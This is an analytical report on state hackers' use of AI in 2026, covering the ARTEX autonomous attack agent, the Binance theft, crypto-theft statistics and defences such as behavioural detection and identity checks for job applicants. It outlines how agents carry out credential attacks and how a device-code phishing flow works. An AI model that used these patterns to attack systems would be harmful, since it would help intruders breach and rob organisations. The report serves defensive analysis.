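As of March, Microsoft had seen hackers experimenting with agents but not using them at scale, which it attributed to unreliable results and operational risk. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft thought agents might eventually refine phishing campaigns continuously, adapt the attackers' servers or watch public sources for new opportunities. The agent that spread most widely that year instead attacked websites and cloud accounts directly.

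By May, Google knew of a suspected Chinese group that had used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike used a memory system to track the target's exposed systems, so it could switch between tools without waiting for instructions. Strix looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. Google described AI as changing from a "passive advisor" to an "active participant" in attacks.

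ARTEX appeared two months later, and the FBI dates its first malicious use to August. The developer took the code offline on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and said the tool was meant for authorised testing. By then others had copied it. Faisal cites a count of more than 130 variants, and a Chinese company now sells a version.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that a search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the program. About 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the code, so the withdrawal clearly didn't stop people from using ARTEX. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

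On 25 November, Microsoft named six groups that had abused ARTEX, including the two North Korean groups and two that work for the Chinese state, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon. Ten days later, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) called ARTEX an example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". The FBI and CISA use the term "super intelligence" for the AI in these tools, but ARTEX runs on the same models that ordinary customers use.

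### What Microsoft saw Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet do

Microsoft published its report on North Korean groups on 29 October. According to IntelFusions' account of the report, the groups began using ARTEX in "late October", so Microsoft had probably been watching them use it for nine days at most. IntelFusions names no victims of these operations and doesn't describe what the groups achieved.

"Using" ARTEX could mean that the two groups broke into companies with it, scanned the internet for weak systems, or tried it on their own machines. IntelFusions also doesn't explain how Microsoft recognised the tool or tied it to the groups. Microsoft has seen many North Korean operations and may have good evidence, but outsiders have less to examine here than in the Kimsuky case, where Genians published file names and keystrokes.

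Microsoft's November report, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), summarises the activity of all six groups together as finding out what is on a network, attacking passwords and other credentials, and exploiting flaws in web applications. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, attributes the same activities to the two Chinese state groups, so it's unclear how much of this Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet did.

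Other hackers were abusing ARTEX by August. The first reported North Korean use came about three months after the tool's release and roughly two weeks after its developer withdrew it. Microsoft considers this quick adoption a sign that North Korea will take up new AI tools as soon as they appear, but the dates support a weaker claim. The North Korean groups may have started earlier without Microsoft noticing, or they may have waited until other hackers' attacks showed that the tool worked.

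Even so, adopting a finished framework is a bigger step than Kimsuky is known to have taken, since Genians found only libraries for building agents. It also takes less work, because Onyx Sleet needed only a copy of ARTEX and a model to connect it to, while Kimsuky would have had to write, test and repair its own program.

### Whose attacks were they?

The most widely reported ARTEX attacks hit South Korean banks. The security firm CrowdStrike suspected an unidentified Chinese speaker, according to the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike's own report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), did not name the attacker. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) reports that the firm found a possible suspect, a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China,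 but could not confirm the link. A Chinese speaker could still be working for North Korea, but the language alone is not evidence of that.

A separate group, which Microsoft calls Storm-3358, began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes the group as seeking money. Faisal lists it as Chinese, but Microsoft's summary does not, and neither links it to North Korea.

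The table lists the main campaigns separately. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes one of them, by VAPOR PANDA, a Chinese group according to CrowdStrike's naming system. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes another, in which hackers searched GitHub for access keys that programmers had left in their code.

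| Attacker | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified Chinese speaker | South Korean financial institutions, September and October | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal information |
| Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese government | Customers of the software company ConnectWise, October | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations |
| Storm-3358, seeking money | Financial organisations, from October | Not given in Microsoft's summary |
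| VAPOR PANDA | Several high-value targets | Not given in CrowdStrike's summary |
| Hackers Microsoft doesn't name in its summary | Organisations with access keys exposed on GitHub | Agents used the keys to act inside the victims' systems |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | Not named by IntelFusions | Not given by IntelFusions |

Sources differ on what the ConnectWise figure of 2,250 organisations counts. The FBI's own alert describes "access" to them, but the version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) and Faisal's summary of Microsoft's findings mention only attempted sign-ins. "Attempted sign-ins" is the safer wording because the attempts may have failed.

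Because anyone can download ARTEX and so many people use it, finding it is also weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Malware that only one group is known to use can help identify that group, but with ARTEX investigators have to look instead at the servers, the choice of victim and what the attackers do with their access.

### How fast the agents work

The most useful speed figure is for Storm-0940, which in several cases took less than three hours from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Most of the group's attempts failed, however, so the figure describes some of its successes, probably against organisations with weak defences, rather than a typical attack.

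Microsoft later said that ARTEX "can" reach lasting privileged access within minutes. Faisal adds that this depends on the target's defences and how the operator has set up the tool. The figure of minutes is best read as what the tool can do in good conditions, and the three hours as what investigators saw.

There is no good human time to compare with Storm-0940's three hours, which only cover the attack up to privileged access. The 20 hours that a human expert would need in the institutes' test of Kimi K3 are for a full attack on a simulated network.

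The ConnectWise attack also produced up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, or about 48 a second, which an ordinary password-guessing script could manage without AI. At that rate, the more than 111,000 failed logins of 11 October would have taken only about 40 minutes. The speed achieved little by itself, because nearly 98% of the activity consisted of account-locked responses, and further attempts on a locked account are mostly wasted.

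Speed alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent ran an attack. The FBI lists better signs, such as quickly changing a request after it fails and using newly found credentials. A simple script follows fixed instructions, while an agent can read an error message and try something else. A skilled person can do this too, but not in seconds and against many targets at once.

Microsoft points out that agents also work through nights, weekends and holidays. A group with few skilled hackers may gain more from these extra hours than from faster break-ins.

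### What would count as an autonomous attack?

In the narrow sense of "autonomous", a person gives the agent a target and a goal, and the agent does the rest without another human decision. In the broad sense, the AI also decides whom to attack and why. The table compares both senses with a hacker who only asks a chatbot for advice.

| Task | Advice from a chatbot | Narrow autonomy | Broad autonomy |
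|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim and goal | Person | Person | AI |
| Planning the steps | Person, with AI suggestions | AI | AI |
| Running the tools | Person | AI | AI |
| Recovering from failures | Person, with AI suggestions | AI | AI |

ARTEX is designed for close to narrow autonomy. The FBI says the tool needs minimal human involvement once the operator has set the objective, and Microsoft says much the same. But the design doesn't show how a particular group used it, and an operator can still stop the agent, correct it or take over after it has found a way in.

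According to IntelFusions, Microsoft judges that people still direct North Korean operations and that these have not become fully autonomous. That judgement would be consistent with a three-hour break-in in which an agent did nearly all the work, because a person who picks the company and tells the agent to get administrator access has still directed the attack. Microsoft's judgement therefore doesn't show that people did most of the work.

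Microsoft's judgement is convincing for North Korean hacking as a whole, which still depends heavily on fake recruiters, false employees and messages to carefully chosen people, none of which ARTEX replaces. The judgement is less informative about the two groups using ARTEX, because Microsoft made it only days after they started. Evidence from other attackers also supports it, though. ThreatRoundup, summarising The Hacker News, reported in December that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

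Supervision does not necessarily limit the scale much. If a break-in takes an agent three hours and needs ten minutes of an operator's attention, one operator could in principle supervise 18 break-ins at once. The group would then be limited by the number of suitable targets and by how much of the access it could use, since people would still have to decide which stolen files matter or how to demand a ransom.

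Hackers also have good reason to supervise their agents. Greig notes that ARTEX doesn't hide its activity by default, and an agent that locks dozens of accounts may alert the victim. As with phishing, discovery does less damage to a thief than to a spy, so Onyx Sleet may use agents freely for ransomware and much more cautiously for espionage.

The best evidence of an autonomous North Korean attack would be the records from the group's ARTEX console. If they showed that a person gave one instruction and the AI then carried out the whole break-in without further human input, the attack would be autonomous in the narrow sense. It would meet the broad definition if the records also showed that the AI chose the victim.

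## How much difference has AI made?

Every North Korean hacking group that Microsoft has ranked has moved beyond experimenting with AI, but nobody has measured how much more they steal or learn because of it. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts reached a record in 2026, mainly because of one theft from the exchange Binance. Binance's own AI tool played a part in that theft.

### How widely the groups use AI

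In October 2026, Microsoft placed eight of the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. IntelFusions lists each group's stage but explains only the lowest and highest.

| Stage | Meaning | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Still experimenting | None |
| Expanding | Not explained | Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) |
| Accelerating | Not explained | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
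| Operationalized | AI is part of the whole workflow | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet |

Kimsuky, the subject of the August warning, ranks below the other seven, but Microsoft still puts it one stage beyond experimenting. Genians, however, described it in August as still doing research. Both could be right, because in the 11 weeks between the two reports Kimsuky began sending decoys made with an AI coding agent.

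The ranking may also be too low. Microsoft sees attacks on its customers and misuse of its own services, but a model running on Kimsuky's server might not show up in either. IntelFusions doesn't say whether Microsoft considered Genians' findings.

The three groups at the top all work mainly for money, which fits the earlier point that thieves gain more from volume than spies do. But Sapphire Sleet also steals cryptocurrency and ranks a stage lower. The scale measures how much of a group's work involves AI, so a group could rank high even if AI saved it only a few minutes at each step.

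### How much North Korea steals

Stolen cryptocurrency is the easiest harm to count because anyone can see transfers on public blockchains. Analysts still have to judge who took it, so totals differ between firms. cyberwarrior76 gives $2.02 billion for 2025, a record at the time. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on 30 October 2026 by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, gives $7.4 billion for 2026 so far and $12.8 billion since 2017. That leaves $5.4 billion for the nine years before 2026.

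| Period | Total | Largest theft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2025 | $5.4 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2025 alone | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | $1.0 billion |

Halfway through 2026, North Korean hackers looked likely to steal far less cryptocurrency that year than in 2025. TRM Labs counted $643 million stolen by them in the first half, about two thirds of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide in that period, according to RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*, a Thai news report. Most of the $643 million came from two attacks in April, on the trading platform Drift ($285 million) and on KelpDAO, another blockchain-based financial service.

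The "everything else" column roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026, but that isn't clear evidence of AI's effect. A handful of attacks again account for much of the 2026 figure, which includes the Drift and KelpDAO attacks and a theft from the exchange Bitget. Five thefts make up 71% of everything TRM Labs has counted since 2017.

Figures from Chainalysis, another tracing firm, seem to show a steadier rise. They show North Korea's share of all reported losses rising from 15% in 2021 to nearly 89% in 2026, and its average theft from $51 million to $186 million, according to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese report. The report notes that nobody had said whether these figures include Binance. They almost certainly do, because Chainalysis puts North Korea's thefts since 2021 at $13.2 billion, while TRM Labs' total since 2017 would be only $6.4 billion without Binance.

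The average is therefore misleading. A total of $7.4 billion at an average of $186 million means about 40 thefts. The 39 besides Binance average about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 figure. This calculation is rough because it combines two firms' counts, but it provides no evidence that the typical theft has grown.

Binance also has a large effect on North Korea's share of the total, which TRM Labs puts at 85% for 2026. Without Binance, it would be about 44%. A rising share is also weak evidence that AI helped, because other thieves can use the same models. AI would raise North Korea's share only if its hackers benefited more from it than other thieves did.

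The hackers also don't keep everything they steal. By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the Binance money. TRM Labs says another $2.4 billion is in cryptocurrencies that no company can freeze. Even without the frozen money, the 2026 total would be about $4.5 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure. UN experts estimated in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could pay for about 40% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). The Bybit and Binance thefts came later.

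### How the largest thefts happened

The FBI blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, which IntelFusions treats as the same group as Jade Sleet. North Korea denies the FBI's accusation. Chainalysis also blames TraderTraitor, partly because the thieves mixed the money with funds from the Bitget theft, which investigators had already attributed to North Korea.

Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack, which took about five months (Constantin, 2026).

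| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool that he had found with a search engine | None |
| September | Put a second engineer through several fake job interviews, then sent him a coding test containing malware | None |
| 20 October | Took over the systems of two wallet developers | Used Binance's internal AI tool |
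| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals | None |

Binance detected the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

The signing service mattered because every cryptocurrency transfer needs a digital signature made with the wallet's private key. An exchange handles too many withdrawals for people to sign each one, so a service signs for "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet. Attackers who can make that service sign don't need to copy the keys. The attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) found that, on the Ethereum blockchain, valid signatures allowed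 a Binance wallet to run the attackers' own code, which they used to empty it.

Constantin doesn't explain what the internal AI tool was or what the attackers got it to do. The tool may have given them access they couldn't have got otherwise, or only saved them time, since they already controlled a colleague's computer. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* treats the case as a lesson about AI inside companies, which seems right. The case resembles the one in which MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE changed a settings file for Claude Code, and the attackers didn't need their own AI model in either case.

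AI may still have played a part in the theft. The second engineer's interviews included a video call with the fake company's supposed chief executive, who could have been a deepfake or a member of the group. AI is also good at tasks like researching the engineers and inventing the company, and Microsoft had seen Jade Sleet build fake companies in June. Microsoft published its ranking about four hours before the money began to leave Binance, so the theft can't have influenced Jade Sleet's place at the top.

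#### Automation is not the same as AI

The speed of the theft prompted much of the early talk of AI. The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes, then made thousands of transfers to hide it. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, said in Sabin (2026), *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, that a computer must have made the transfers. An ordinary script could have made them. Chainalysis noticed that many of the thieves' addresses received exactly one unit of the cryptocurrency TRX before any larger sum, which looks like a fixed rule. An AI model may have written the script, but the speed of the transfers doesn't show whether one did.

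Moving quickly didn't fully work either. The thieves rushed to exchange stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, for ether, which nobody can freeze. They lost about 12% by trading $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether, and the first freezes still came within 54 minutes of the start of the theft.

Sabin also reports that TRM Labs found the hackers began preparing only 36 hours beforehand. Binance's later account shows that those 36 hours can cover only the last stage of preparation, perhaps setting up wallets.

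On 2 November, the day before Binance published its account, Bloomberg quoted security experts who suspected that AI was involved because recent attacks had become so complex and precise. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) presents this suspicion as fact in its headline, although the article says that nobody had confirmed it.

#### The earlier thefts

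The evidence of AI in the other large thefts is no stronger. In the Bybit case, the hackers tampered with the web page that staff used to approve transfers, so that a transfer to the hackers looked routine. Researchers suggested that AI may have helped in the attacks of spring 2026, but they also described weeks of manipulation and in-person meetings with the targets.

Some thefts are too old for generative AI to have mattered much. Hackers took more than $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain network built for a video game, in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2016 they tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million.

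### What the clearest AI case is worth

HexagonalRodent, the group that leaked some of its prompts, allows a rough comparison between AI use and money stolen. It stole at most $12 million a quarter, which would be $48 million a year, or about 2.4% of North Korea's 2025 total. At that rate, it would need more than 130 years to match the Binance theft.

The difference per person is even larger. HexagonalRodent seems to have about 31 operators, so it takes in at most about $1.5 million per operator per year. Experts quoted in *North Korea's Hackers Supercharge Crypto Heists With AI Skills* (Soobin Kim, 2026) say TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. The Binance theft alone comes to about $530 million per member, before any funds were frozen. If North Korea wants money, a small improvement in its best team is worth far more than a large one in a team like HexagonalRodent.

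This comparison can't measure AI's total effect. HexagonalRodent may have stolen much less than $12 million, and it could have stolen some of that without AI. But more successful groups also use AI, and the 2.4% doesn't include what AI helped them steal. The calculation also assumes that one quarter of 2026 was typical and compares it with 2025.

It may also understate what many such groups could do together. About 42 of them, or 1,300 people, would match the 2025 total, and North Korea has thousands of hackers. But they would all target the same cryptocurrency developers, who would grow more suspicious with every fake coding test, so later groups would probably earn much less than the first.

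### The case that AI has changed the threat

People who think AI has made a large difference mostly point to speed. Park Seong-su, a researcher at the security company Zscaler, told Bloomberg that "the barriers to such skills have dropped significantly" and that operations now go much faster. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs thinks TraderTraitor's recent techniques suggest extensive AI use. Microsoft (2026) says that attackers in general have the same aims as before but now work faster and on a larger scale.

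Microsoft analysts gave the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison on the company's podcast in March (Microsoft, 2026). They had followed one profit-seeking group, not necessarily North Korean, for about three years. Its methods had changed little until the previous six months or so, when it began trying new kinds of attack, dropping those that failed and expanding those that worked. The analysts credited AI, but new members, more money or a new boss could also explain the change, and there was no comparison group to help rule these out.

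Volume has risen too, at least in job fraud. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, head of Pindrop Security, told Sabin that North Koreans made up 1 in 343 job applications across its customers in 2025 and 1 in 47 in 2026, a sevenfold increase. Some of the increase may come from better detection or a change in Pindrop's customer base. Few applications lead to a job offer, so companies may not have hired many more North Koreans.

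The argument about skill is the most specific to North Korea. cyberwarrior76 points out that the country has many people who can use a computer but few first-rate programmers, and that it judges its units by the money they bring in. So a tool that makes a mediocre worker adequate is worth more to it than one that makes an expert slightly better. Anthropic's records of workers who seemed unable to write basic code without Claude support this, as do HexagonalRodent's leaked prompts.

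cyberwarrior76 goes too far in treating the record thefts of 2025 as consistent with this. About three quarters of that money came from Bybit, and the group responsible was TraderTraitor, which nobody considers mediocre. The argument works much better for wages from fake jobs, which need large numbers of passable workers. It also relies on a cyber workforce of 30,000, a number that cyberwarrior76 could not trace to its supposed source.

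### The case that its role is overstated

Sceptics can point out that hackers used fake recruiters, coding tests and tampered software before they had good language models, and that these methods were enough to get into Binance. cyberwarrior76, who sees AI as a real but gradual change, cites Google's February 2026 statement that it had not seen state hackers gain any breakthrough ability from AI.

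The fake job applications show that even familiar methods can do more harm once they take less effort. Google's statement is also becoming outdated. In May, Google concluded that APT45 had built up more exploits than it could practically have managed without AI, and by late October two North Korean groups were using ARTEX. Both uses go well beyond better-written emails, though neither is a new kind of attack.

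The hackers' own skill is another reason to doubt that AI has made much difference. AsiaOne's *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026) cites experts who count them among the world's most prolific cryptocurrency thieves. North Korea selects its best students early and trains them at special institutions, so a successful theft can be explained without AI. The best counterargument is that a team of a dozen has very little time. Its members may not need a model to teach them anything, but they could still use one to research hundreds of employees, and investigators would see no sign of inexperience in that use.

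Some of those raising the alarm also stand to profit from it. Zscaler and Pindrop sell security products. TRM Labs, where Carlsen works, has launched an AI product for investigators that it advertises as a way to disrupt "AI-enabled crime". In SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon*, the warning that AI leaves defenders less time to respond comes from the head of SlashID, a security company. cyberwarrior76 especially distrusts percentages in such firms' annual reports, because a firm that finds more AI-assisted attacks may just have become better at detecting them, and it seldom publishes the total behind the percentage.

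But companies that sell AI have a good commercial reason to play down its misuse, and OpenAI told Expel that HexagonalRodent had made only limited use of ChatGPT. Some of the best evidence also came from the hackers themselves, through leaked prompts, their own list of wallets and recordings of their job interviews. A security vendor can exaggerate what this material means but didn't make it up.

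### What nobody has measured

Neither side has an estimate of what the hackers would have done without AI. Simply comparing years can't provide one, because although AI improved between 2025 and 2026, most of the year's total was determined by the amount in Binance's hot wallets on 29 October, which had nothing to do with the hackers' AI models.

A better method would use the fact that some groups took up AI earlier than others:

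effect of AI ≈ change among early adopters − change among late adopters

The subtraction removes whatever affected both, such as the price of bitcoin. Microsoft's scale isn't enough for this, because it ranks only eight groups at one moment and doesn't record when they changed stage. A single very large theft by any of them would also dominate the result.

AI's effect would be easier to detect in the hackers' routine work than in the total amount they steal. Investigators could compare how long a group takes to replace malware after a security firm exposes it, how many fake companies it runs per operator, or what share of its messages get a reply. With only 40 thefts a year, random variation would obscure almost any effect of AI, but a group sends thousands of messages, so a change in the reply rate would be easier to see. Google, Microsoft and the recruitment sites probably already have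 some of this information.

So far, there is good evidence that AI saves labour, but the evidence that it caused any of the largest thefts is weak. Its effect on Kimsuky's spying is even harder to judge because there is no public record of what spies have read. If a local model helped the group find one important email in a stolen archive, the victim and Microsoft would probably not know.

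## Which defences still work?

The most dependable defences check what a file does on a computer or verify a job applicant's real identity, because AI can polish an email or a résumé without changing either. Refusals and account bans by AI companies stop working once hackers run a model themselves. Hardly anyone has published figures on how many attacks a given defence prevents, so the argument for most defences is based on how the attacks work.

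### Good writing is no longer reassuring

Generative AI removes bad grammar, odd translations and clumsy layout so easily that Genians considers them increasingly unreliable signs of phishing.

Mistakes are still a warning sign, such as the "(temporary value)" in Kimsuky's August decoys, but a message without mistakes may be just as dangerous. Grammar was always a poor test for diplomats and academics because they get plenty of legitimate email from people writing in a second language.

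Microsoft advises companies to judge messages less by their wording and more by how the sender behaves, which servers delivered them and whether they make sense in context. It detected and blocked a password-stealing campaign that had probably used AI-generated code to hide what it was doing (Microsoft, 2025). This is some evidence that the approach works, but one case doesn't show how often AI-made disguises succeed.

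### Judging a file by what it does

Genians recommends watching what happens after someone opens a file. In the GitPower attacks, a disguised shortcut started a script, the script scheduled a hidden task, and the task contacted GitHub. Each of these steps also happens for innocent reasons in any large company, so investigating every case would take all of a security team's time.

The events become suspicious when they occur together. The table uses invented figures for a company with 10,000 computers.

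| Event | Innocent cause | Chance per computer per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut starts a PowerShell script | An administrator's tool | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| A script schedules a hidden, repeating task | A program that updates itself | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| A script contacts GitHub | A programmer's daily work | 1 in 20 | 500 |

If the three events are independent, the chance of all three happening innocently on one computer in a day is

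1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

A network of 10,000 computers would then produce one false alarm every ten days instead of 800 a day. If one real attack also occurs each month, about one alert in four will be genuine, and a small team can handle that many alerts.

The events aren't independent. A company's own installer might do all three, and if it runs on 50 computers in a morning, it will set off 50 false alarms. EDR software, which monitors the programs on each computer, reduces false alarms by recording which program started which. It can then raise an alarm only if the shortcut started the script that scheduled the task, and ignore unrelated events from the same day. Administrators can also exempt the installer, though an attacker who learns of the exemption may try to imitate the installer.

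Genians lists further signs that narrow the search:

- The shortcut came out of a downloaded archive.
- Its command is unusually long.
- A harmless PDF opens while other commands run in the background.
- New scripts appear in folders meant for temporary files or program settings.
- A program downloads encrypted code under the name of a picture.
- A program uses a GitHub account or access token that has nothing to do with the company's work.

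The last sign is especially useful at a software company, where contact with GitHub means very little. But it is harder to check, because network equipment normally detects only that a computer contacted GitHub, not which account it used.

Defences also have to act quickly. In the youth-camp attack, the hidden task first ran about five minutes after the victim opened the shortcut, and the attackers began collecting information only after that. Software that blocks the task as soon as it appears can stop the attack before any information leaves the computer. An analyst who has to read the alert first will probably be too late. With automatic blocking, however, every false alarm interrupts someone's legitimate work.

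Genians argues that AI cannot hide what malware does on a computer. Malware does have to act, but security software may not recognise its actions as malicious. Leading EDR products missed HexagonalRodent's malware at first because it looked like a programmer's normal work. When Genians demonstrated its own product on the GitPower shortcut, it gave no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. The approach is sound, and other companies sell similar software, but customers can't tell from this demonstration how well any product performs.

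### Phones and home computers

Kimsuky also uses QR codes to avoid monitored computers. The FBI's *North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (2026) describes four cases from May and June 2025. In one, the hackers posed as a foreign adviser, asked the head of a think tank about events on the Korean peninsula, and included a QR code that supposedly opened a questionnaire. In another, they sent staff of an advisory firm an invitation to a nonexistent conference, whose QR code led to a registration page and then to a fake Google login.

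People scan QR codes with their phones, which their employers often don't monitor. The link is inside an image, so email filters that check written links may miss it. According to the FBI, such attacks often end with the theft of a session token, the data that keeps someone logged in. The hackers can then use the account without passing the second login check themselves, and send more phishing from it.

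The FBI recommends checking with the sender through another channel before scanning a QR code, and installing link-checking software on work phones. It also recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. A common form is a hardware key that responds only to the real website's address, so it won't work on a fake Google page.

Freelance developers are a natural target for fake coding tests, and they are harder to protect because many work on their own computers with no security team or EDR. In one case Microsoft describes, the fake recruiter gave each target a username and password for the website that held the test. The login probably made the site look more like a real company's.

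A freelancer can open such a test on a virtual machine that holds no passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware may still run, but there will be little for it to steal. Having an AI model read the code first has also exposed several fake recruiters, although a clean result doesn't prove that the code is safe. Both precautions take little effort, but fake recruiters look for people who badly want the job, and those people may skip both.

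### Why searching for Ollama won't find Kimsuky

Searching a company's computers for Ollama, GPT4All and Msty would not have revealed Kimsuky's models, because Genians found these programs on the attackers' own servers. The same limitation applies to cyberwarrior76's advice to watch for local AI programs "where they have no business being". A decoy written by one of those models reaches the victim as an ordinary document, and stolen files leave the victim's network in the same way whether a person or a model will read them.

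The search can find AI programs that employees have installed without permission, which a company may want to know about for other reasons. It would also find a model that an attacker had installed on a victim's computer, but none of the North Korean cases described so far involved that.

cyberwarrior76's second suggestion is more useful. Companies can look for programs other than web browsers that contact hosted AI services. This could reveal malware that asks a hosted model for new code while it runs. Programmers' tools contact the same services all day, though, so the company first needs a list of the programs it allows.

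### Checking who is applying for the job

AI has made written applications weak evidence of who sent them. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, a guide to North Korea's fake remote workers, therefore focuses on checks that involve a live person or an independent record. The table lists the main checks and how workers might get round them.

| Check | What it can reveal | How workers might get round it |
|---|---|---|
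| Camera on in several interviews | Someone who avoids being seen, or a different person each time | Pay the same stand-in to attend every interview |
| Identity document held up to the camera | A face that doesn't match the document | Put the worker's photograph on a stolen document |
| References contacted by phone or video | Invented jobs and employers | Have an accomplice answer |
| Phone number and profiles compared with those of other people | One group running several identities | Buy new numbers and open new accounts |
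| Notarised proof of identity | Forged documents | Rent the identity of someone who takes part |

Each check has a weakness, but getting round all of them takes more people and money. The checks work better when the employer controls them. If the applicant supplies a referee's phone number, another member of the cell may answer, so it is safer to call the former employer's main switchboard. Microsoft also suggests keeping recordings of interviews. A manager can then catch a stand-in by comparing the person who was interviewed with the one who starts work.

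Live video can also expose a deepfake. According to Microsoft, the false face may break up when the person moves quickly, the light changes or something passes in front of it, and the lips may lag slightly behind the voice. An interviewer can ask the applicant to turn sideways or pass a hand across their face. cyberwarrior76 recommends unscripted requests like these because they are hard to prepare for. Better software will probably fix some of these faults, and the test won't catch a stand-in who uses their own face.

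Microsoft calls staffing firms the easiest way for North Korean workers to reach a company, probably because employers assume the agency has checked the worker, when it may have looked only at documents. Employers can avoid this problem by repeating the identity check themselves. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft gave much the same advice in October 2026, so Microsoft evidently thinks these checks still work against applicants who use AI.

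#### After the worker starts

Some signs appear only after the company laptop has arrived. Microsoft advises companies to look for a new employee who immediately installs remote-control software and uses it with a VPN, is rarely seen on camera, or works at odd hours. Good work doesn't rule out fraud, because some employers told Microsoft that their North Korean workers were among their most talented staff.

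Another sign is "impossible travel", where an account signs in from New York and an hour later from north-eastern China. One person couldn't have travelled the roughly 11,000 kilometres in that time. Microsoft feeds this and other weak signals into a machine-learning system that picks out suspicious accounts, which analysts review before warning the customer. The method catches workers who mistakenly sign in directly from abroad, but it misses those who use a well-run laptop farm, because the company's laptop is in the United States.

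cyberwarrior76 argues that hardware keys tied to one device would break the laptop-farm model. This seems too optimistic. The helper who receives the laptop could receive the key as well, and press it when asked. It would still make the helper's job more tiresome and stop the worker from logging in on another machine.

Microsoft warns that these signs don't prove someone is North Korean. Honest people also have broken cameras, use VPNs and work at night. A company that fired everyone who matched one sign would mostly fire innocent employees, so it makes sense to treat a match as a reason to check the person's identity again. Once a company confirms a case, Microsoft recommends treating it as an insider threat.

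### Blocking device code sign-in

In October, Microsoft's technical recommendations included blocking device code sign-in wherever possible. This method is for equipment without a keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The screen shows a short code, which the user types into a web page on a phone or laptop to sign the screen in to their account.

Attackers can turn this round. IMDA's *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, describes a campaign that worked roughly like this:

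1. The attacker starts to sign in on their own device and gets a code from Microsoft.
2. They email the code to the victim, with a message saying that a file requires a login.
3. The victim enters the code on Microsoft's real website and logs in if necessary.
4. Microsoft gives the attacker's device access to the victim's account.

The website is genuine, so the victim has no fake one to notice and even a hardware key would respond. Multifactor authentication doesn't help much either, because the victim completes the second check for the attacker. The codes normally expire after 15 minutes, but the campaign avoided this limit by generating new ones automatically, according to Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover*.

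Most companies would lose little by blocking the method. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a record of edits to Microsoft's help pages, customers rarely use it but attackers often do. Microsoft's *Block authentication flows with Conditional Access policy* recommends blocking it as completely as possible. Administrators should first run the rule in "report-only" mode, which records whom it would have blocked without blocking them.

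Some meeting-room equipment still needs device codes. Microsoft suggests allowing them only for that equipment and only from a particular network location. An exempted meeting-room account can use device codes for any application the rule covers, so Microsoft advises keeping the list of exceptions short and monitoring it.

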